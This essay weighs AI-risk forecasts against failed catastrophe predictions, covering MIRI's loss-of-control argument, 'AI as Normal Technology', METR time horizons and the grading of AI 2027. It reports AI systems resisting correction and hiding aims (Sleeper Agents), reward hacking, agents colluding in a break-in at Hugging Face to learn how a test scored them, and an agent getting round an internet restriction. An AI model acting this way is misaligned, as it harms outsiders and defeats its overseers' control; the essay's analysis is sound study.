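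Yudkowsky avoids giving dates. He once said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they should reach in 2027 or 2028, but that phrase is too vague to score. His central claim is about what will happen if somebody builds a superhuman AI, so years without a catastrophe before then can't refute it. Several years in which people lived safely alongside such an AI would come close to refuting it.

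Other forecasters have given probabilities of disaster in 2027. In *AI #194*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects critics to declare them all discredited if the year passes quietly. He thinks they should lose about as much credibility as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver gave Donald Trump a chance of about 29 per cent when some others gave him 1 per cent. Had Clinton won, a reader who had trusted both equally should have favoured the others by 58 to 42. Someone who gives disaster in 2027 a 29 per cent chance should lose a similarly small amount of credibility if it doesn't happen. Someone who calls it nearly certain should lose almost all credibility, so Mowshowitz's comparison doesn't apply to them.

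### What false alarms cost

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic, contrary to the view that they do little harm compared with missed warnings. His examples are the American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which sped up the nuclear arms race, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pessimists Archive cites the forced sterilisations in India as another example, and argues that slowing AI would kill people whom AI-designed drugs could have saved.

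Pinker also thinks constant alarm makes people give up. His evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, a hostile examination of his chapter on existential threats. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved. This is suggestive at best, because the survey can't show that warnings made anyone gloomy or that gloomy people would otherwise have done more. The critic, who writes about extinction risks himself, replies that he has always stressed how much there is to hope for, and accuses Pinker of cherry-picking his evidence.

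In the example of the imaginary technologies, a society that takes precautions after every alarm takes them 207 times, and 198 of those are wasted. Assuming that the precautions always work, this is worthwhile as long as each one does less than about a twenty-third of the harm it would prevent. The pause in gene splicing after 1974 would easily pass this test, since it delayed most of the work by less than a year. Compulsory sterilisation to prevent famines would not, and it harmed its victims whether or not the famines were coming.

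The calculation is harder to rely on for extinction, because the harm from almost any precaution is small compared with the death of everyone. Suppose delaying AI leads to a million deaths because new drugs arrive late. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 8,200. But by the same reasoning, anyone who can describe a way for the world to end, however far-fetched, can demand enormous sacrifices to prevent it. Alexander concedes that nobody has a good theory of when to ignore tiny probabilities.

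The assumption that the precaution works also deserves more doubt than it usually gets. A delay might let a more reckless developer take the lead. It could then raise the risk by one in 8,200 and lead to the million deaths as well. Whether that would happen depends on who obeys the delay, and we can't determine it from past false alarms.

Pinker and Alexander disagree less about precautions than their quarrel suggests. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously in his September letter, and asks for careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander also wants more safety research, but he wants an international agreement to slow AI down as well. Independent oversight is a small enough burden to be worth having even if the risk of catastrophe is well under 1 per cent. A worldwide slowdown could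 be a very large burden, so the case for it depends much more on how large the risk is and how much a slowdown would reduce it.

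## How do AI risk forecasts differ from the forecasts that failed?

Failed forecasts count most against AI warnings that repeat their mistakes, so we need to examine the reasoning behind each warning. The best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction is that people will lose control of an AI far more capable than they are.

### How people might lose control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *The Problem* gives a shorter version, which has five main steps:

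1. AI will go far beyond human ability. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to outplaying every human in three days.
2. It will pursue goals persistently, because a long and difficult task requires working around obstacles. This doesn't take feelings. The chess program Stockfish has none, but it always plays to win and changes its plans when an opponent blocks them.
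3. Its goals will be wrong. Engineers don't write goals into a modern AI. They train it until it behaves well, and it could behave well for many different reasons. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that now leads them to junk food.
4. It will resist correction. An AI can't achieve its goal if somebody switches it off or changes the goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent both.
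5. There will be no second try. Engineers usually improve a system by watching it fail, but nobody would survive this failure.

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments act soon and aggressively. The argument needs all five steps, so anyone who reaches 90 per cent this way must be about 98 per cent sure of each step, on average, given the ones before it. At 80 per cent for each step, the chance of extinction would fall to 33 per cent, which would still be a terrible risk.

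### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean like electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI affects the world only when people use it, and that people change how they work slowly. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, until owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. People are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous, and with good reason. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds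 of cases in real hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the main safeguards belong outside the AI. An organisation can give a system access only to what it needs, monitor it, and have it shut down automatically if it crosses a set limit. They expect ordinary caution to catch an AI that takes orders too literally. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

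"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by pursuing the wrong goal, a "speculative" risk. By this it means that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Its example is an asteroid that seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until astronomers took more measurements. The comparison is fair, but it is a reason to investigate the risk, as the paper also recommends, rather than to assume that it is small.

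In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that outside controls are enough even if an AI lacks the right goals, and that governments can give speculative risks a low priority.

### The features compared

The first four rows of this table list features that AI risk forecasts seem to share with the forecasts that failed, and the last four list differences.

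| Feature | Forecasts that failed | AI risk forecasts | Who disputes this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Coal use would grow by 3.5 per cent a year | The tasks AI can complete will keep doubling in length | MIRI, whose argument names no growth rate |
| Neglecting adaptation | New crops would gain "only a decade or two" | Safeguards will not be ready in time | MIRI, which argues that people can't adapt after a fatal failure |
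| Changing the date | The famines of the 1970s became those of the 1970s and 1980s | The *AI 2027* forecasters have changed their dates since publication | Nobody |
| Confident experts | The Paddocks considered India hopeless | MIRI's leaders put extinction above 90 per cent | Nobody |
| The role of invention | It relieves the shortage | It creates the danger | Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI also strengthens defences |
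| Paying for the harm | Buyers pay more and look for substitutes | Outsiders bear the risk, and nobody pays them | Narayanan and Kapoor, who think regulation can make companies pay |
| Reacting to countermeasures | Coal and wheat do not react | An AI might hide its aims or resist | Narayanan and Kapoor, who call deception an engineering problem |
| A second try | People try again after a failure | The first failure may kill everyone | Safety researchers who expect smaller failures first |

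The four differences are clearest when we compare AI with shortages, but some older hazard forecasts had the same features. An enemy air force reacts to defences, and igniting the atmosphere would have allowed no second try. The Los Alamos physicists could deal with the danger of ignition in advance because they understood the physics well enough to calculate a safety margin. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI's goals.

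**Invention.** Rapid invention ended many shortages, but in AI it may bring the danger closer unless safeguards improve as fast as the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think safeguards can keep up, because defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers do, and a better AI can help detect deception by another. This is plausible for software, which a company can repair in hours, but less reassuring for biological weapons. Nobody can update the human immune system that quickly, so the defence has to work earlier, for example by screening orders for dangerous materials.

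Slow adoption protects less against these dangers than against sudden job losses. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They say their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI is abnormally dangerous because its risks can surprise even its developers.

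An AI acting on its own could also cause harm before it is adopted. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, before any customer had used them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that AI could be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual "at first".

A shortage encourages innovation when somebody has to pay for it, but most of the people whom an AI company puts at risk are neither its customers nor its shareholders, and they can't charge it for the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is an old problem. Steamboat owners, meatpackers and mining companies all neglected safety until regulation made it expensive to do so. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has the best safety record, while Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulation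 of social media has been less successful, because it is hard to prove which harms the companies caused.

Holding a company liable would be harder still if the harm were extinction. A court can't make a company pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to bring a lawsuit. The people who run the company would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful that the owners of a polluting factory lack. But they may still take the risk if they believe that a rival otherwise will.

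Unlike coal, an AI might behave differently when it is being watched, and researchers have seen early signs of this. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, described an AI trained to follow secret instructions. MIRI reports that the AI hid these instructions during tests and tried, not very competently, to work out when lying would get it released. MIRI also fears that training an AI to stop having dangerous thoughts may only teach it to conceal them.

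Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to keep up with deceptive AI, partly because engineers can examine an AI's internals, which they can't do with a human liar. This helps only as far as they understand what they find, and at present they understand rather little. The paperclip robot example doesn't address the fear of deception, because ordinary tests would catch a system too stupid to behave well but might miss one that behaves well in order to pass.

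### Would there be a second try?

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and After, when it could. Engineers have to get its goals right Before, and those goals must still hold After. A passage from their book's online notes, reprinted in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares this to choosing a dictator. If you tested your colleague Bob by making him the mock dictator of a town, he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

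An alignment researcher answers in the same discussion that there would be many Bobs. One would do an intern's work, the next a junior employee's, and later ones would manage teams or run a town. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher finds this very unlikely and expects to see progressively larger failures well before one could kill everyone. People might explain those failures away, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

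A simple example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose AI goes through seven generations, and each time there is a 5 per cent chance that safety methods which worked on the last generation fail on the new one. The chance of at least one failure is about 30 per cent. If only the seventh generation is strong enough to kill everyone, the chance of a fatal failure is 5 per cent, and earlier failures would help engineers reduce it further. Yudkowsky and Soares think the seventh generation is unlike the other six because it is the first with a real chance of defeating humanity. If the methods have a 50 per cent chance of failing on that generation, the six earlier successes give little reassurance.

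The researcher is probably right that there will be failures to learn from. The break-in at Hugging Face was one. But such failures help only if their lessons carry over to a stronger AI, and nobody has shown how far they do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers have sometimes succeeded at the first attempt, as with some space probes, but only with well-tested theories to rely on. However, a participant in the discussion remarks that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions doesn't by itself make failure likely.

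If a dangerous AI would behave perfectly until it could win, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. This makes the theory hard to refute, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks the book on that ground. Some evidence could still count against the theory, though. When the alignment researcher asked what would change the pessimists' minds, one reader said he would be somewhat reassured if today's models almost never failed the safety tests they already face. Another warned that developers who try to reduce measured failures may remove only the ones they can see.

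Extra time would also help. A commenter on the forum version of *The Problem* thought that three years of work with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover a third as likely. Dividing MIRI's 90 per cent estimate by three would still leave a 30 per cent chance of extinction.

### Seven doublings

Forecasts of when AI will become that capable often project a steady growth rate forward, as Jevons did for coal consumption. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. In the spring of 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Anthropic said in June that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months.

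A person who works full time puts in about 2,000 hours a year. To get from 16 hours to 2,000, the horizon has to grow 125-fold:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7 doublings

Seven doublings of four months each take 28 months. Counting from March 2026, when METR evaluated the model, an AI would complete a year's work half the time by July 2028. The date depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Months to reach 2,000 hours | Date |
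|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | 28 | July 2028 |
| 6 months | 42 | September 2029 |
| 7 months | 49 | April 2030 |
| 12 months | 84 | March 2033 |

None of these rates is absurd. METR's own estimates include doubling times of about three months for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The alignment researcher who answered Yudkowsky and Soares assumed that horizons quadruple every year, or double every six months. The starting point matters much less than the growth rate. If the true horizon in March was only 8 hours, the forecast date would be later by just one doubling time. Similarly, 50% more coal would have extended Jevons's forecast by only eleven years.

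Several things must hold for the extrapolation to come true:

- The starting figure must be sound. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the extrapolation begins where the measurements stop being trustworthy. Jevons could at least compare each year's coal output with his curve. Nobody can properly check even the next doubling until METR has longer tasks.
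- The rate must hold for seven more doublings. If each took 20 per cent longer than the one before, they would take about 52 months in all. If AI helped to speed up its own development and each took 10 per cent less time, they would take about 21. Developers would probably also need much more computing power, electricity and money.
- The test tasks must resemble real work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, which says little about whether it could practise law. A task that a computer can mark automatically is usually tidier than a year in an office.
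- Succeeding half the time must be enough. A company might not let an AI run a year-long project with an even chance of failure, although a criminal who could make many attempts might not mind.

Even if all of this holds, the extrapolation supports only the first of MIRI's five steps and perhaps part of the second. It is not evidence about whether the AI would have the wrong goals or whether people could stop it.

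### Running out of text

Someone who has learned to distrust extrapolation might instead expect AI progress to stall, and one forecast gave a specific reason why it could. In October 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI published *Will we run out of data?* Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and developers were using more every year. The paper projected that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, probably before 2026. Lower-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

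This was a scarcity forecast much like Jevons's, with a stock, a growth rate and a date. It was also conditional, predicting that progress would slow unless developers found new sources of data or learned to use data more efficiently.

In 2024 the group revised the forecast. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as hand-picked collections, and that training a model on the same text several times could still improve it. The estimate of usable text rose from about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, to about 300 trillion. The forecast date moved only to between 2026 and 2032 because demand was growing so fast. If developers use two and a half times as much text each year, a thirtyfold increase in supply lasts less than four years longer.

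Meanwhile developers found other ways to improve their models. They used existing models to write new training text. They also gave models mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded the attempts that worked, so that a model could learn from its own attempts as well as from human writing. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early and prominent model trained this way. METR measured a time horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for the best model it tested in early 2026.

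The condition for a stall in progress failed, as Ricardo's did when farming improved and cheap grain arrived. Developers had a strong incentive to relieve the shortage because they were competing for customers, and a failed experiment did them little harm. Other shortages, such as chips or electricity, might still hold them back, and a power station takes longer to build than a data set. But people who cite failed scarcity forecasts against warnings about AI should also expect forecasts of an AI stall to fail for the same reason.

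In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep growing quickly, so they found it strange that their original essay became more popular after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

### Are the forecasts really plans?

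Recht objects instead that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are really company plans. He says they draw on conversations with engineers and on speeches by executives and investors, and that engineers with enough money and authority can make the world fit a plan. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), likewise complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that people assume its employees must know best.

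If Recht is right, forecasters who follow company plans should do well at predicting what companies build and worse at predicting what happens afterwards, which no company controls. *What 2026 looks like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021 before co-writing *AI 2027*, fits this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society much more slowly than he does, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". Kokotajlo has conceded that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

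This only weakly supports Recht, because American forecasters between 1890 and 1940, who had no plan to copy, were also worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies themselves. Kokotajlo was also writing more than a year before ChatGPT, when companies were spending a small fraction of what they spend now. Well-funded plans can fail too. Governments have funded nuclear fusion research since the 1950s, and no fusion power station yet supplies electricity to the public.

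The objection fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well than it fits *AI 2027*. They want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, which is no company's plan. Recht claims that the companies want a "machine god" to rule the Earth, whether it kills people or keeps them as pets. Several companies say they are trying to build superhuman AI, but that doesn't mean they want it to kill anyone. Extinction is a prediction about how their plan would go wrong, so the prediction can't come from the plan.

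Recht's objection is a reason to think less of the forecasters, but hardly a reason to think AI is safer. Some of the world's richest companies are now trying to make the first part of the AI forecast come true, whereas nobody in 1865 was trying to use up Britain's coal by 1961. Their efforts make that part more credible than extrapolation alone would. Recht himself concludes that we should be frightened of what the technologists want. He is also right that progress at this rate needs ever more resources, so the investors and governments who provide them could slow it down.

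## How have earlier predictions about AI fared?

Some predictions about modern AI are now old enough to check. Judged by the five verdicts used for older warnings, the alarming predictions did better than the writer Casey Mock suggests, and some of the reassuring ones did badly. Mock thinks the predictions of the "doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception", a view the psychologist Gary Marcus quotes approvingly in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*.

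### Too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing English. The company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. OpenAI had warned only of ordinary misuse, but newspapers reported that it had built an AI too dangerous to release, and critics still cite the episode as a failed prediction of catastrophe. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In November it published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

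Meanwhile, in August, two students at Brown University used about $50,000 worth of computing to train their own copy of the full model and put it online. Anyone could download it for more than two months before OpenAI's release, and no flood of fake news followed. Since the copy didn't cause that harm, OpenAI's caution can't have prevented it, and the warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. Much better models now write a great deal of spam, so the general worry looks early rather than silly. The precaution delayed a model with few practical uses by nine months.

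### The elections of 2024

A more serious fear concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or pictures made with AI. About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the biggest global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. The same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden won easily.

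Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who later wrote "AI as Normal Technology", examined *WIRED* magazine's collection of 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half of the uses were not intended to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders so that the government couldn't punish real ones. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI, by editing a photograph or hiring an impersonator.

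Journalists could only collect fakes that somebody had noticed, and the study didn't measure votes. But a deepfake that swung a national election would probably have attracted a lot of attention, and nobody has produced a convincing example from 2024. Technology companies had promised that February to fight election deepfakes, but their promise can't do much to explain the lack of an example if the same lies were easy to tell without AI. So this too was mostly a false alarm. Later elections may still be at risk, because fake video has improved a great deal since then.

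### Radiologists, and everyone else's job

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that software would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

The ten years have passed, and the software has improved much as Hinton expected. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support reduced the number of scans radiologists had to read by 44 per cent, and they found 29 per cent more cancers. But in 2025 American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, more than ever before, and still had trouble filling vacancies. Reading scans takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and doctors order more scans when scanning gets quicker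 and cheaper, much as ironmasters burned more coal when their furnaces improved.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. On that narrower claim, he was right about the mechanism but wrong about the timing. His advice to stop training radiologists was bad, and patients would now be waiting longer for their results if medical schools had followed it.

It is too early to judge wider forecasts of job losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. So far this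 looks less like the mass unemployment people feared in 1964 than like the decline of handloom weaving, which happened largely because young people went into other work. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

### A trial with 153 novices

AI companies have also warned that their models might help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues tested part of this fear in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks of the kind involved in working with viruses. About half could use language models, and the rest had only the internet.

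In the group with AI, four of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the group without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the true figure could plausibly have been anything from 0.7 to 2.6.

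This is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in a couple of months. But it doesn't cover the much stronger models of late 2026, or how much AI helps people who already have laboratory experience. We therefore don't yet know whether the warning was right, although anyone who said the 2025 models would make the work easy for beginners was wrong.

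### What did the warnings of 2023 claim?

Few of the well-known warnings about AI contained a prediction that could have failed by now, although critics often say that people keep predicting the end of the world from AI and being wrong. The March 2023 open letter that called for a pause gave no date for a disaster, and neither did the one-sentence statement about extinction that Hinton and hundreds of others signed that May. Hinton did estimate in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people in five to twenty years, which means between 2028 and 2043.

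This saves the signatories from having been wrong, but they can't claim to have been right either.

Some campaigners proposed rules that now look much too strict. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy non-profit, proposed heavy requirements for models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, including that developers stop work on a model or withdraw it if they couldn't prove it trustworthy. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, had already passed that threshold, and no catastrophe followed. Requiring a safety check isn't the same as predicting a disaster, but the threshold shows roughly where its supporters thought the danger might begin, and it was far too low.

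### Agents that broke the rules

Warnings about how AI would misbehave have held up much better. In 2016, researchers including Amodei warned that an AI rewarded for a high score might find ways to raise the score without doing the job. The same year, OpenAI published an example from an AI it had trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It kept crashing and catching fire, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

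By 2025, METR was finding that some of the best language models cheated on programming tests, for instance by tampering with how a test measured their speed. This makes it harder to dismiss the earlier example as a quirk of a badly designed game.

METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face the month before. They were among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test calculated its scores. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during badly set up tests. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round a restriction on its internet access.

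The mechanism that researchers described in 2016 is therefore real, and it now harms outsiders. The incidents support two steps of MIRI's argument: AI systems will work around obstacles, and training can leave them with aims their developers never intended. But the incidents give much less support to the other steps. None of the agents was close to being capable of overpowering humanity, and OpenAI was able to stop its own.

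People who think AI is a normal technology also expect accidents and bad security, so the incidents are only modest evidence about which camp is right. A reader might start with a 10 per cent estimate that AI will eventually escape control. If she thought such a break-in was 90 per cent likely in a world where it will, and 60 per cent likely in a world where it won't, the news should raise her estimate to about 14 per cent.

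In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the podcast host Yascha Mounk raised the incident with Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford. Kaplan replied that he couldn't rule out extinction by AI but would rank it with an alien invasion, and he blamed films and science fiction for the fear. The comparison might have been fair in 2016. It's a poor one now that AI has broken into a company's computers, while an alien invasion is still hypothetical. Kaplan could more reasonably say that a break-in is very far from killing everyone.

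### Two per cent for a gold medal

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included experts on the subjects in question and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. They also made short-term forecasts, and in 2025 the institute scored the ones that had come due. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI in fact achieved by mid-2025:

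| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than they got, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four. It matters because the superforecasters were also less worried about the long run. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the AI experts.

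The institute's results don't show that the worried group was also right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions the institute could score, including those on other subjects, and people who did well on short-term questions didn't have noticeably different views about long-term risk.

Some people who worry about AI also expected it to arrive later. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the world from the amount of computing it would need, and her middle estimate was about 2050. According to Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she got the growth in spending and the price of computing nearly right, but assumed that better algorithms would make each calculation go 30 per cent further every year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years,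 30 per cent a year multiplies what a computer can do by less than 4, while 200 per cent a year multiplies it by 243. Her careful model, like Jevons's, depended on one growth rate more than on almost anything else.

### What Pinker expected of language models

In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander lists three occasions on which, by his account, Pinker doubted that language models would get much better. The first was in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. The second, in 2022, concerned simple sums. Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023, Pinker pointed out that models at the time couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive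 in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

These predictions were reasoned and consistent with Pinker's view of intelligence as a collection of special skills. On that view, there is no single quantity to extend from mice to people to superhuman machines. He adds in his letter that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment.

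Alexander answers that a rough quantity is enough. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one general factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. The models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets. He also recalls a joke paper from 2017 that claimed to prove machines could never be bigger than people, because size has many dimensions and nobody can say which one counts, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

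This is a good reply to the claim that extrapolating AI ability makes no sense. It's weaker evidence about skills that no test covers, because the general factor comes from tests that companies train their models to do well on. It also doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. Even a very clever AI that designs a new drug has to wait for trial results.

According to IT之家, relaying a report by The Decoder, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect companies to release their products so recklessly. The second admission may matter more, because he had relied on engineers to be careful. Neither affects his argument that a machine wouldn't want to dominate people unless somebody built it that way.

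In the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote a reassuring essay that listed weaknesses of large language models (LLMs). He wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain in which LLMs truly act autonomously". About a year later, hundreds of them attacked a company without anyone telling them to. He also wrote that it "beggars belief" to expect a solution to every weakness on his list within 24 to 36 months. That deadline falls between the summers of 2027 and 2028, so he may yet be right. He meant to reassure people only about the timing, and he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety even if it has ten or twenty years.

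### Marking AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because the scenario is full of numbers and dates. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced it, graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

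Individual results varied widely around this average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, the best score rose from 72 per cent to 85 by the middle of 2025 in the scenario, but the actual best was only 74.5. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The leading companies were also closer together than in the scenario, with gaps of up to two months instead of three to nine.

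The forecasters graded themselves by averaging their 15 numerical predictions by category, which gave a lower score than the 75 per cent from a simple average. They did this because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They also disclosed that they had drawn one of their published curves wrongly. Progress on METR's time horizons was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve showed, but 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from their model.

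Other scorecards for AI forecasts with deadlines show similar results. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own predictions, most of them for the year ahead, with 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* grades a set of 2024 essays in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast human-level AI by 2027. It leaves that forecast open but marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, because Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

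The *AI 2027* forecasters kept revising their dates:

| When they made the forecast | What they were forecasting | When they expected it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that can do all of a company's programming | March 2027 |
| December 2025 | The same | May 2031 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's researchers | Even odds of arriving before 2029 |
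| November 2026 | The same | During 2027 |

The April and August 2026 dates are Daniel Kokotajlo's, and he tends to expect faster progress than his colleagues. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色 (2026) attributes the delay of about four years in December 2025 to the group's new model, which took more account of limits such as electricity and chips. Kokotajlo then moved his date from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August the dates had moved only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

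The large change in November came mostly from METR, which had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic looking at unpublished models and internal data. It found that scores on Anthropic's own index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026)). At the earlier rate, the company's progress in that year would have taken about two years. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from researchers using AI.

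Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated from this that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance, and they couldn't confidently explain why the model had failed. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

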